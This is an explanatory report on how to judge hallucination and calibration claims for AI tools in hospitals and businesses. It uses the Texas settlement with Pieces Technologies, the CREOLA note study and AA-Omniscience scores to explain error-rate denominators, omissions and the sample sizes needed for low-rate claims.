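# Reliability claims for AI in clinical and business settings: what calibration and hallucination metrics can and cannot certify

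## Reliability claims and the terms needed to judge them

A reliability claim for an AI system is a statement about how often the system is right, usually made by its seller or the laboratory that built the underlying model. Hospitals encounter these claims when buying software that drafts clinical notes, law firms when buying research tools, and banks when buying assistants that answer customers. Most of these products run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word. Sellers describe their reliability mainly with hallucination rates and calibration scores. A hallucination rate is how often the system states something false or unsupported. A calibration score measures how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Both metrics can be useful and honestly reported, but readers can still infer more from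 them than the underlying tests support. In 2024, a dispute over one such number reached the attorney general of Texas.

### The Pieces Technologies claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that reads electronic health records and drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. On September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company. In the press release, the Texas Attorney General (2024) alleged that the company's published figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have misled hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products. The allegation rested on Texas's deceptive trade practices statute. The Federal Trade Commission has used similar laws to investigate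 AI companies, according to the law firm Goodwin's client alert, *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024).

Pieces denied wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement does not mention product safety, and that the industry has no shared way to grade the severity of hallucinations in clinical summaries. Paxton's release contains no competing measurement, and his office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated.

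The settlement carries no financial penalty and runs for five years, though Pieces may ask to end it after one. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. According to Goodwin, Pieces may instead have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also give current and future customers documentation of the data or models used in training, intended uses, known limitations, and the kinds of misuse that make errors or harm more likely.

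Trying to interpret the original number shows why these duties matter. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system selects summaries at random, a second AI checks them against the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. On that description, the physician never sees a summary that the second AI has passed. If the second AI catches nine in ten severe hallucinations, the true rate is about a tenth higher than the measured one. If it catches one in ten, the true rate is ten times the measured one. A buyer would want physicians to read a random sample of the unflagged summaries before relying much on the headline figure.

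In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, after its first million summaries, and said that it guaranteed its rate by contract. The later figure of 1 in 100,000 is a hundred times lower. The product may have improved that much, and the company said that its error rate was falling rapidly. But a narrower definition of "severe" or a less sensitive check could also produce the same drop, and a buyer could not tell which had happened from the numbers alone. Smarter Technologies, which bought Pieces in September 2025, put the product's output at more than 10 million documents. If the rate is per document, 1 in 100,000 allows up to 100 severe hallucinations in 10 million documents, and 1 in 1,000 allows up to 10,000.

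Claims also lose qualifiers when people repeat them. The 2023 figure was the share of summaries with severe errors, but D Magazine left out the word "severe" and reported it as the share with errors.

### What the words mean

Pieces had a point about the missing standard. Another seller, Abridge, whose software drafts notes from recorded consultations, writes in Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* of reducing such errors to "near-elimination" and grades their severity on definitions of its own. One company's "severe" and another's "major" need not cover the same mistakes. Five terms need fixing before any comparison:

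- A *hallucination* is content that an AI system states as fact although it is false or the source material does not support it. Tortus' *Hardening The Shell*, from a maker of clinical software, gives the case of a patient who takes paracetamol when needed and a drafted note that says 500 mg twice daily.
- An *omission* is something important in the source material that the output leaves out, such as a follow-up appointment missing from a discharge letter.
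- A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions or cases with a fixed scoring rule, for example 200 old prescriptions on which a system earns a point for each dosing error it finds.
- The *deployed configuration* is the system as users meet it, with its model version, instructions, retrieved documents, interface and human review; a note-drafting tool whose output a physician must sign is a different configuration from the same model in an open chat window.
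- *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct at that confidence: if a system attaches 90% confidence to each of 200 suggested diagnosis codes, about 180 of them should be right.

Hallucination can mean output that the source document does not support or output that is factually false, and the same output can meet one definition but not the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, to summarization, where it covers anything the input document does not support, even if it is true. A discharge summary that adds "former smoker" to a record that does not mention smoking therefore contains a hallucination, even if the patient used to smoke. A tool that answers drug questions from general knowledge is instead judged on whether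 its answers are factually correct. By that second definition, a summary that copies a wrong allergy from the record also contains a hallucination, although the record supports it. The choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures", according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026).

A low rate of "extrinsic" errors can mean two different things, because researchers define the term differently. In summarization research, an error is "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if it cannot be verified from the source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for errors that contradict the training data or external reality.

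Clinical studies also classify the same mistake differently. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, lists a wrong dosage under "factual errors" and reserves "hallucinations" for content that the source documents don't support. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, erroneous dosing advice makes up 19 of the 42 hallucinations that reviewers found in the system's basic mode. The same wrong dose could raise the hallucination rate in one study but not in the other. Differing definitions are one reason why *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool its results into a single estimate.

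Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confident error should count as a hallucination, because a phrase such as "I am not sure, but" alerts the reader to check the answer. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Hallucination rates reported in this literature may therefore include answers that expressed uncertainty.

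### Four claims that sellers and critics run together

With the terms fixed, the argument between Pieces and Texas looks less like a disagreement about one fact. The word "reliable" can stand for any of four claims:

1. The model scores well on a benchmark.
2. The product, in its deployed configuration, makes few errors.
3. The remaining errors rarely mislead the people who use it.
4. The use is safe enough, given the harm an error can do and what staff would do without the system.

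Sellers have fair reasons to start with the benchmark. It is cheap to run, repeatable, and allows comparison between products, and a model that does badly on a relevant one is unlikely to make a good product. But a product's error rate can change greatly even when the test cases stay the same. In the prescription study, an AI reviewer checked the same 213 outpatient prescriptions in two modes. It hallucinated on 42 (19.7%) in the basic mode and on 10 (4.7%) with drug information added to its input. Thirty-three prescriptions drew hallucinations only in the basic mode and one only in the augmented mode, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. A seller could have quoted either figure as the hallucination rate of "the model".

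An error count also doesn't show how the errors affect readers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes an instrument for users to rate a model's reliability, separates whether a text misled anyone from error labels, which classify the text itself. In the 2023 announcement by Pieces Technologies, a hospital's chief medical officer cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians made as support for the product. Clinicians might make few edits because there are few errors, or because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This risk matters because model-written text is often indistinguishable from an expert's, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* observes. Interpreting an edit count therefore requires knowing how many errors there were to find.

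A low hallucination rate can be misleading about safety because it leaves out other errors that can cause harm, such as omissions. Stanford University (2026) reported physicians' feedback on 100 hospital discharge summaries drafted by a tool called MedAgentBrief. Physicians found few hallucinations (2%) but more omissions (25%) and inaccuracies (20%). The one summary that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm contained an omission. It said that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the nine-day treatment course was already complete or that the oral drug was preventive, for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers then judged that this summary posed no risk, so qualified readers can disagree about harm. Physicians rated 88 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm and 21 as having mild potential, and nobody reported severe harm.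 These ratings are a reasonable argument for using the tool, and a stronger one than the 2% hallucination rate.

Whether a tool is "safe enough" also depends on the alternative. The Pieces Technologies announcement cited studies in which as many as 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors. If a hospital's own notes have a similar error rate, an imperfect drafting tool could still improve them.

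Pieces was defending the second claim, while the attorney general's release moved from the second claim to the fourth in a single phrase. The company was right that doubts about an error rate do not show that a product is dangerous, but an accurate error rate would not have shown the hospitals that it was safe either.

### Why language models produce fluent errors

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts a model until its probabilities match the text it learns from. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur everywhere, so models learn them almost perfectly. But a private person's birthday follows no pattern, and if the training text gives it once or never, the model still tends to complete "She was born on" with a plausible date in good English. Fluency and truth come from different regularities in the text, so fluent writing is not evidence that a statement is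 true.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this intuition in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Suppose a model is used to sort a pool of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a set probability. The model's error rate when generating statements is then at least about twice its error rate when sorting them. The bound assumes that wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right, and that the model's probabilities broadly match the training text. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday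 facts, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

Much of what a clinical note has to get right is, like the birthday, specific to one person, such as a patient's dose or allergy. General training cannot supply such facts, so the product has to give the model the patient's record. The prescription study found that this removes many errors but not all. Of the 10 hallucinations that remained, 8 concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs. Models also make mistakes on questions they can answer correctly. Kim and colleagues compare this to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. Both people and models often answer correctly when the question is reworded.

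Later training reduces hallucination, but developers usually judge its results by scores that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give zero for both a blank and a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The effect appears in their comparison of two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, so a buyer who ranked the two by accuracy would have picked the model that hallucinates more.

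Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on whether the system may decline to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating across all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only questions stored in a database and otherwise said "I don't know". Both claims are correct, and in practice a seller can lower a system's hallucination rate by having it answer fewer questions.

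### The order of checks

*The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) suggests that buyers use the terms of the Pieces settlement as questions for any AI supplier. These questions are a good place to start because nobody can test a rate without knowing how it is defined. A reviewer can then consider whether the rate applies to the ward or office where the system will run.

1. Pin down the claim. Which of the four is it, what counts as an error, how does the seller define "severe", what is the rate a fraction of, and who or what did the marking?
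2. Ask how many cases stand behind it. A rate of 1 in 100,000 takes roughly 300,000 properly checked cases to support, even if not one of them contains an error.
3. If the system reports its confidence, check that the confidence is calibrated, and find out what share of cases the system answers itself and what it does with the rest.
4. Compare the tested system with the one on offer. A different model version, record format or patient population can each change the result.
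5. Measure errors in local use, omissions included, along with how many of them staff catch and how often staff make similar errors unaided.
6. Match the evidence to what regulators and consumer law require for that use.
7. Decide, with the conditions for withdrawing the system written down beforehand, and keep measuring, since a supplier can change the model after the contract is signed.

A hospital looking at the Pieces advertisement in 2024 would have had to stop at the first check and write to the company. The settlement now requires Pieces to be prepared to answer such an inquiry.

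## Establishing what a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations that checkers found divided by the number of places where one could have occurred. Suppliers can honestly count different things for either number, and the choice can change the rate by a factor of ten or more. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread must reflect differences in system quality, but nobody can tell how much until the rates are in the same units.

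### The CREOLA study

The lowest figure in that range matches the result of *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), often called CREOLA after its checking platform. The study published enough of its counts to show how such a rate is calculated. Doctors read notes on mock primary-care consultations and checked every sentence by hand. A language model had drafted nearly all of the notes.

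The study consisted of 18 experiments with 25 consultation transcripts each, which produced 450 notes. Most experiments gave the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4, different instructions or a different sequence of steps. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and marked an omission wherever a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript had no counterpart in the note. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

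| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences marked | 191 | 1,712 |
| Divided by | 12,999 note sentences | 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The doctors found nine omissions for every hallucination. The omission rate (3.45%) is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate (1.47%) because the two rates have different denominators.

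Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, meaning false denials of clinically relevant facts. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan section of the note, which sets out next steps for colleagues and patients.

The 1.47% is also an average over very different configurations. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total. Another configuration produced 3. One experiment used notes that clinicians had written, and another had the model repair a deliberately bad note. The study therefore doesn't establish a 1.47% error rate for any product on sale. A product's rate might be much lower or much higher, depending on how well it is designed.

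All seven authors worked for Tortus, which sells note-drafting software, and so did the senior clinicians who settled disagreements. On its web page about the study, *CREOLA*, the company calls itself "the safest AVT enterprise supplier on the market" (AVT, ambient voice technology, is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note). The study tested no rival product, so it can't support that claim. But the authors published their counts and prompts, which is far more than Pieces had made public about its own rate. They also graded every error as if no clinician would review the draft, which is harsher than normal use.

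### From sentences to documents

A doctor signs a note, not a sentence. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%.

Thirty sentences is close to the study's average of 29. For major hallucinations alone, the same calculation gives about 18% of notes. Software can therefore hallucinate in under 1.5% of sentences and still produce hallucinations in more than a third of notes.

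Independence is a simplification, because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, which leaves fewer notes with any error. In this study they clustered by configuration, and 54 of the 191 hallucinations fell in 25 notes. Even if each of the other 137 fell in a separate note, only 162 of the 450 notes (36%) would have contained one. The figure calculated by assuming independence is also 36%, so it is about the highest the true share could have been.

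The conversion also matters for Pieces' advertised rate of 1 severe hallucination in 100,000. If the company counted summaries, and each had 30 sentences, it was claiming about one severe hallucination in 3 million sentences. If it counted sentences, about 1 summary in 3,300 would contain one.

Some evaluators use a smaller unit, the atomic claim, which is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. The sentence "She takes metformin 500 mg twice daily for diabetes" contains at least four: the drug, the dose, the frequency and the reason. If only the dose is wrong, an evaluator counting sentences records one error out of one, while an evaluator counting these four claims records one out of four. Rates per claim therefore tend to be lower than rates per sentence, and rates per document tend to be the highest.

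OpenAI published a chart in which some GPT-5 models have hallucination rates close to 1% on LongFact and FActScore, two tests that check the claims in long factual answers. One version of GPT-5 has a hallucination rate of 81% on another benchmark. The questions there are harder, but most readers would also misunderstand what the 81% is a percentage of.

### A rate that leaves out the correct answers

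The other benchmark is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident. An AI grader, meaning a language model that marks another system's outputs, then sorts each reply into one of four classes. For example, the right answer to a question about the heating value of a type of coke is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

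The hallucination rate is then

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

Correct answers appear nowhere in this fraction. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to give the right one. To find the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, multiply the rate by the share of questions it did not get right:

wrong answers ÷ all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

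A model with 90% accuracy and a 90% hallucination rate gives wrong answers to 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of questions. A model with 50% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate gives wrong answers to 0.50 × 0.30 = 15%. The first model makes fewer errors even though its hallucination rate is three times as high.

The table applies this to results that Jackson and colleagues reported in 2025. The last two columns and the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from their figures. The last column ignores partially correct answers.

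| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the four and the fewest wrong answers per question asked. But it answered so few questions that a larger share of its answers were wrong than for any of the others. A law firm whose staff will act on the tool's answers should care most about the last column. If the tool passes questions it can't answer to a librarian, the firm also needs to know how many to expect.

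Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the current version, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of the model's answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, about twice that of Claude 4.5 Haiku a year earlier, although Fable 5.2 gets far fewer questions wrong.

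On the current version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. The share of all questions a model gets wrong can never exceed its hallucination rate, so those two get at most 4% of questions wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, and on an earlier version Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1%. A small model can reach such a figure by declining nearly everything. The net score has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

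The metric is still useful. A hospital may well want to know what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, particularly if local questions will be harder than the test's, and accuracy alone would not show that. Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of its overall index. A seller who quotes only one of them leaves out the figure a buyer needs to interpret it.

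Two details limit comparisons even within this benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and a different AI grader, and that the company removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, though the models had not changed, so scores from the two versions can't be compared. Claude Fable's scores are also labeled "fallback". When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, safety filters passed about 8% of tasks across its index to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. A fallback score therefore measures the two models together, and a buyer would need to run the same pair to expect the same result.

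### Inferences the doctor never voiced

Unlike short factual questions, clinical notes have no answer key, and checkers disagree about when a transcript "supports" a sentence. Suppose a patient describes burning stomach pain after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen. The doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers but never says "peptic ulcer disease", and the drafted note lists that as the diagnosis. Under CREOLA's definition, a strict checker would call the diagnosis a hallucination.

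Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that inferring things nobody directly stated is ordinary clinical reasoning. They had an AI grader check the same notes from 100 consultations under two sets of instructions. When the grader had to flag every claim that nobody had directly stated, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it could consult medical terminologies and accept paraphrases and medically reasonable inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators checking those notes arrived at 10.4%.

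Many of the strict grader's flags are unjustified. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had said "Zestril", a brand name for the same drug, and "emesis" because the patient had talked about vomiting. A seller measured this way could reasonably object, and a developer who trained a model to satisfy such a grader would get notes that merely repeat the conversation's wording. Human writing can also score badly on literal tests. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, an automated check scored plain-language cancer summaries by human experts as 40.6% hallucinated, against 9.6% for AI-written scientific summaries. The two sets came from different collections, so the figures don't fairly compare people with machines, but the likely explanation for the experts' higher rate is that they had added background to help lay readers.

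The lenient standard also has problems. In the worked example, the second grader accepted "alert, in no acute distress", an examination finding that nobody had said aloud, and "consider GI referral if symptoms persist", a plan the doctor had not mentioned. Later readers of the record will take both for the doctor's own words. The grader also accepted the claim that ibuprofen had caused the ulcer. Asgari and colleagues classify a cause that a model supplies without explicit support as a "causality" hallucination, and they counted 20 of these.

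A lenient count can also miss plain errors. The sample note in Vachhani and colleagues' paper describes a 54-year-old with a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but the transcript gives no age. The patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. One pack-year is a pack a day for a year, so the figure is right only if he smoked about a pack a day. The paper's breakdown of the note's claims lists neither the age nor the pack-years. The match between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a grader and a group of people can reach similar averages while flagging different claims. The work comes from Augnito, which sells clinical speech software and would benefit from the lenient count, as would its competitors.

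The choice of standard should depend on who reads the draft and when. A doctor who reviews it minutes after the consultation can treat an inferred diagnosis as a suggestion and accept or delete it, preferably with the software marking which lines it inferred. If notes go into the record with little review, the stricter standard is safer, though it should still allow for synonyms. A buyer can ask for both rates, because the difference between them shows how much the software adds by inference.

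### Weighting errors by harm

A misspelling of a patient's employer and a wrong dose of insulin each add one to a hallucination count. Evaluators have tried several ways to distinguish minor errors from dangerous ones, but the practice is still rare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 medical summarization studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety.

The simplest method is to sort errors into grades. Asgari and colleagues divided errors into major and minor, then placed the major ones on a grid borrowed from medical-device safety. One side gives the likelihood of the error, in five bands from below 1% to above 90%. The other gives the worst plausible consequence, from brief upset to the death of several patients. "Major" is also a level on this second scale, where it covers the death of one patient, so a seller who reports "no major errors" should say which meaning they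 intend. An earlier study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, adapted the World Health Organization's patient-safety classification for a similar purpose.

A harsher method gives no credit for any work that contains a serious hallucination. In Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, an AI system drafts legal documents for 120 tasks, and a draft with one material hallucination scores zero even if it meets every other criterion. This suits work in which a single invented fact can ruin the whole document. But a draft with one such error scores the same as a draft with ten, so a firm can't use the score to estimate how much correction to expect.

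Other methods attach numerical weights. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a "Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score" for answers to patients' questions. Software searches each answer for risky phrases, such as instructions to stop a drug or advice against seeking care, adds up a weight for each phrase it finds, and adjusts for length:

score = (sum of weights) ÷ (1 + log(1 + number of tokens)),

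where tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. On 200 invented patient questions, the largest of three related models gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers, and the middle-sized one in 2.5%. An ordinary error count might well have missed that difference. But despite its name the score does not detect hallucinations. If a patient reports chest tightness and breathlessness, "go to the emergency room" raises the score although it is good advice. Doshi set the weights by hand, tested only small models, and recommends the score for comparing models, not for deciding whether to deploy one.

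Any set of weights is a judgement about which harms matter, and a hospital's judgement may differ from a supplier's. The hospital is better off asking for the number of errors in each grade, so it can calculate a total with its own weights.

### Why omissions need their own measure

A note-drafting tool can lower its hallucination rate by writing less, just as a question-answering system can by declining to answer. The two best configurations in the CREOLA study show the trade-off between hallucinations and omissions on a small scale. Over 25 notes each, one produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. A buyer who compared only major hallucinations would choose the first because it had one fewer, despite its 10 major omissions.

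Asgari and colleagues found that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are the more dangerous kind of error. This is true of a single error picked at random, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. Minor omissions also outnumbered minor hallucinations, so omissions were the larger total problem in this sample, whatever weights are given to major and minor errors.

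Omissions are also harder to find. A doctor reading a draft may notice a dose that looks wrong, but nothing on the page shows that an allergy is missing. The checker has to start from the source and decide what mattered, and that decision also affects the denominator. CREOLA divided omissions by all the sentences in the transcript, about 110 per consultation, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain. Dividing by only the clinically relevant sentences would have given a higher rate. Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that the right level of omission depends on context, since a summary has to leave things out.

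One practical remedy is to list in advance what each document must contain, such as allergies, medication changes and follow-up appointments, and report the share of those items that are missing. Evaluators can report omissions alongside hallucinations in harder tasks too. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, compared single models with a system in which several model instances work together. With the combined system, the mean hallucination rate fell from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. The study rated harmfulness separately. Because the omission rate also fell, readers can rule out that the system hallucinated less merely because it left more out.

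### Questions for whoever quotes a rate

A supplier that has measured its product properly should be able to answer these within a day or two.

1. What are the two numbers behind the percentage? "191 of 12,999 sentences" can be converted into other units, and "1.47%" can't.
2. How many of those units does a typical document contain, and what share of whole documents had at least one error?
3. Did the denominator include questions that the system declined, or leave out those it answered correctly? If so, what were its accuracy and its abstention rate on the same test?
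4. How did the checkers treat synonyms, standard phrases and inferred diagnoses? What would the rate be if every inference counted as a hallucination?
5. How many errors fell into each severity grade, who assigned the grades, and did they assume that somebody would correct the draft?
6. How many omissions did the same documents contain, and who decided what was important enough to count?
7. Does the figure come from the configuration on offer, or is it an average or the best of several?
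8. Who did the checking, who employed them, and may the buyer's own staff re-mark a random sample?

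## Working out how much testing a low rate needs

A buyer who knows how many outputs were checked and how many had errors can work out how far chance could have moved the error rate. If doctors check 200 notes and find no errors, the true rate might still be one bad note in 67. Studies of clinical AI often skip this calculation. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 142 studies in which people evaluated language models for healthcare, which found that sample-size calculations were lacking.

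### When checkers find no errors

Suppose a tool makes an error in a share p of cases, and errors are independent of one another. The chance that a test of n cases contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the highest rate still compatible with a clean test is the one at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

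p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The rule of three gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate when n trials produce no events. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no complications.

Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free cases, and supporting the rate Pieces advertised, below 1 in 100,000, takes about 300,000. A hospital that runs a pilot on 500 notes and finds no errors can say only that the rate is probably below 1 in 167.

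Very few organizations could check 300,000 cases by hand. Physicians in Croxford and colleagues' study took about 10 minutes to evaluate one AI-written summary against the notes behind it. At that speed, 3,000 summaries take 500 hours and 300,000 take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI graders, reports that one grader scored the same kind of summary in 22 seconds. Its scores agreed well with physicians' (a correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect). A supplier that quotes a very low rate has therefore almost certainly relied on automated grading or on sampling after launch.

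Some statisticians object to the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that an analyst should combine the test with whatever else is known and report the full range of plausible rates. If earlier experience with a tool is equivalent to about one error in 1,000 cases, and a new test adds 3,000 cases without an error, the best single estimate is about 1 in 4,000, well below the rule's upper bound of 1 in 1,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that summing several upper bounds overstates the risk even more. Suppose a test of 3,000 notes finds no wrong doses, no wrong allergies and no mixed-up patients. Each kind of error has an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, and these sum to 3 in 1,000. But because the test found no errors of any of the three kinds, the upper bound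 for all three together is still 1 in 1,000.

Both points are right about decisions. A hospital comparing the expected cost of two tools should use best estimates. But the bound is better for a buyer checking a seller's claim, because it depends only on the test, while a best estimate would also depend on earlier experience supplied by the seller.

### When checkers find some

Most tests do turn up errors, and then the exact binomial interval replaces the rule of three. If checkers find x errors in n cases, the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which x or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Spreadsheets can calculate both:

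lower limit = BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x)

One error in 1,000 cases gives an interval from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. A seller could truthfully report "0.1%" from such a test, although the result hardly narrows down the true rate.

A claim that a rate is *below* some figure depends only on the upper confidence limit, so the whole 5% error allowance can go on that side (0.95 in place of 0.975). The table shows how many cases a test then needs.

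| Errors found | Cases needed for "below 1 in 1,000" | Cases needed for "below 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 1,700,000 |

Common errors are much easier to measure. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had medically trained annotators check 5,543 question-and-answer pairs that a Llama model had written from textbook passages. They report a hallucination rate of 19.7%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 18.6% to 20.7%. (The Wilson interval is an approximation, but at this sample size it is very close to the exact one.) A test that large can show whether the rate is nearer 20% or 25%, but even if it had found no errors, it would have been far too small to support a rate of 1 in 100,000.

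### Sentences from the same note

These formulas assume independent cases, but errors cluster in difficult notes, such as those made from a poor recording. A second sentence from the same note therefore adds less information than a sentence from a different note.

The usual correction is the design effect. Take m sentences from each note, and let r be the correlation between errors in any two sentences of the same note. The variance of the total error count is then larger than it would be for independent sentences by a factor of

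design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

Dividing the number of sentences by this factor gives the number of independent sentences that would be equally informative. If r is 0, the factor is 1 and the number of sentences is unchanged. If r is 1, every note is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the factor is m and the test is only as informative as one independent sentence per note.

The CREOLA study covered 12,999 sentences, about 30 per note. If errors within a note have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the sentences give as much information as about 5,300 independent ones. The 95% interval around the study's 1.47% error rate widens from roughly 1.3–1.7% to 1.2–1.8%. At this error rate, even a correlation this small means that when one sentence in a note is wrong, any other sentence in it has a 6.4% chance of being wrong too, more than four times the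 average.

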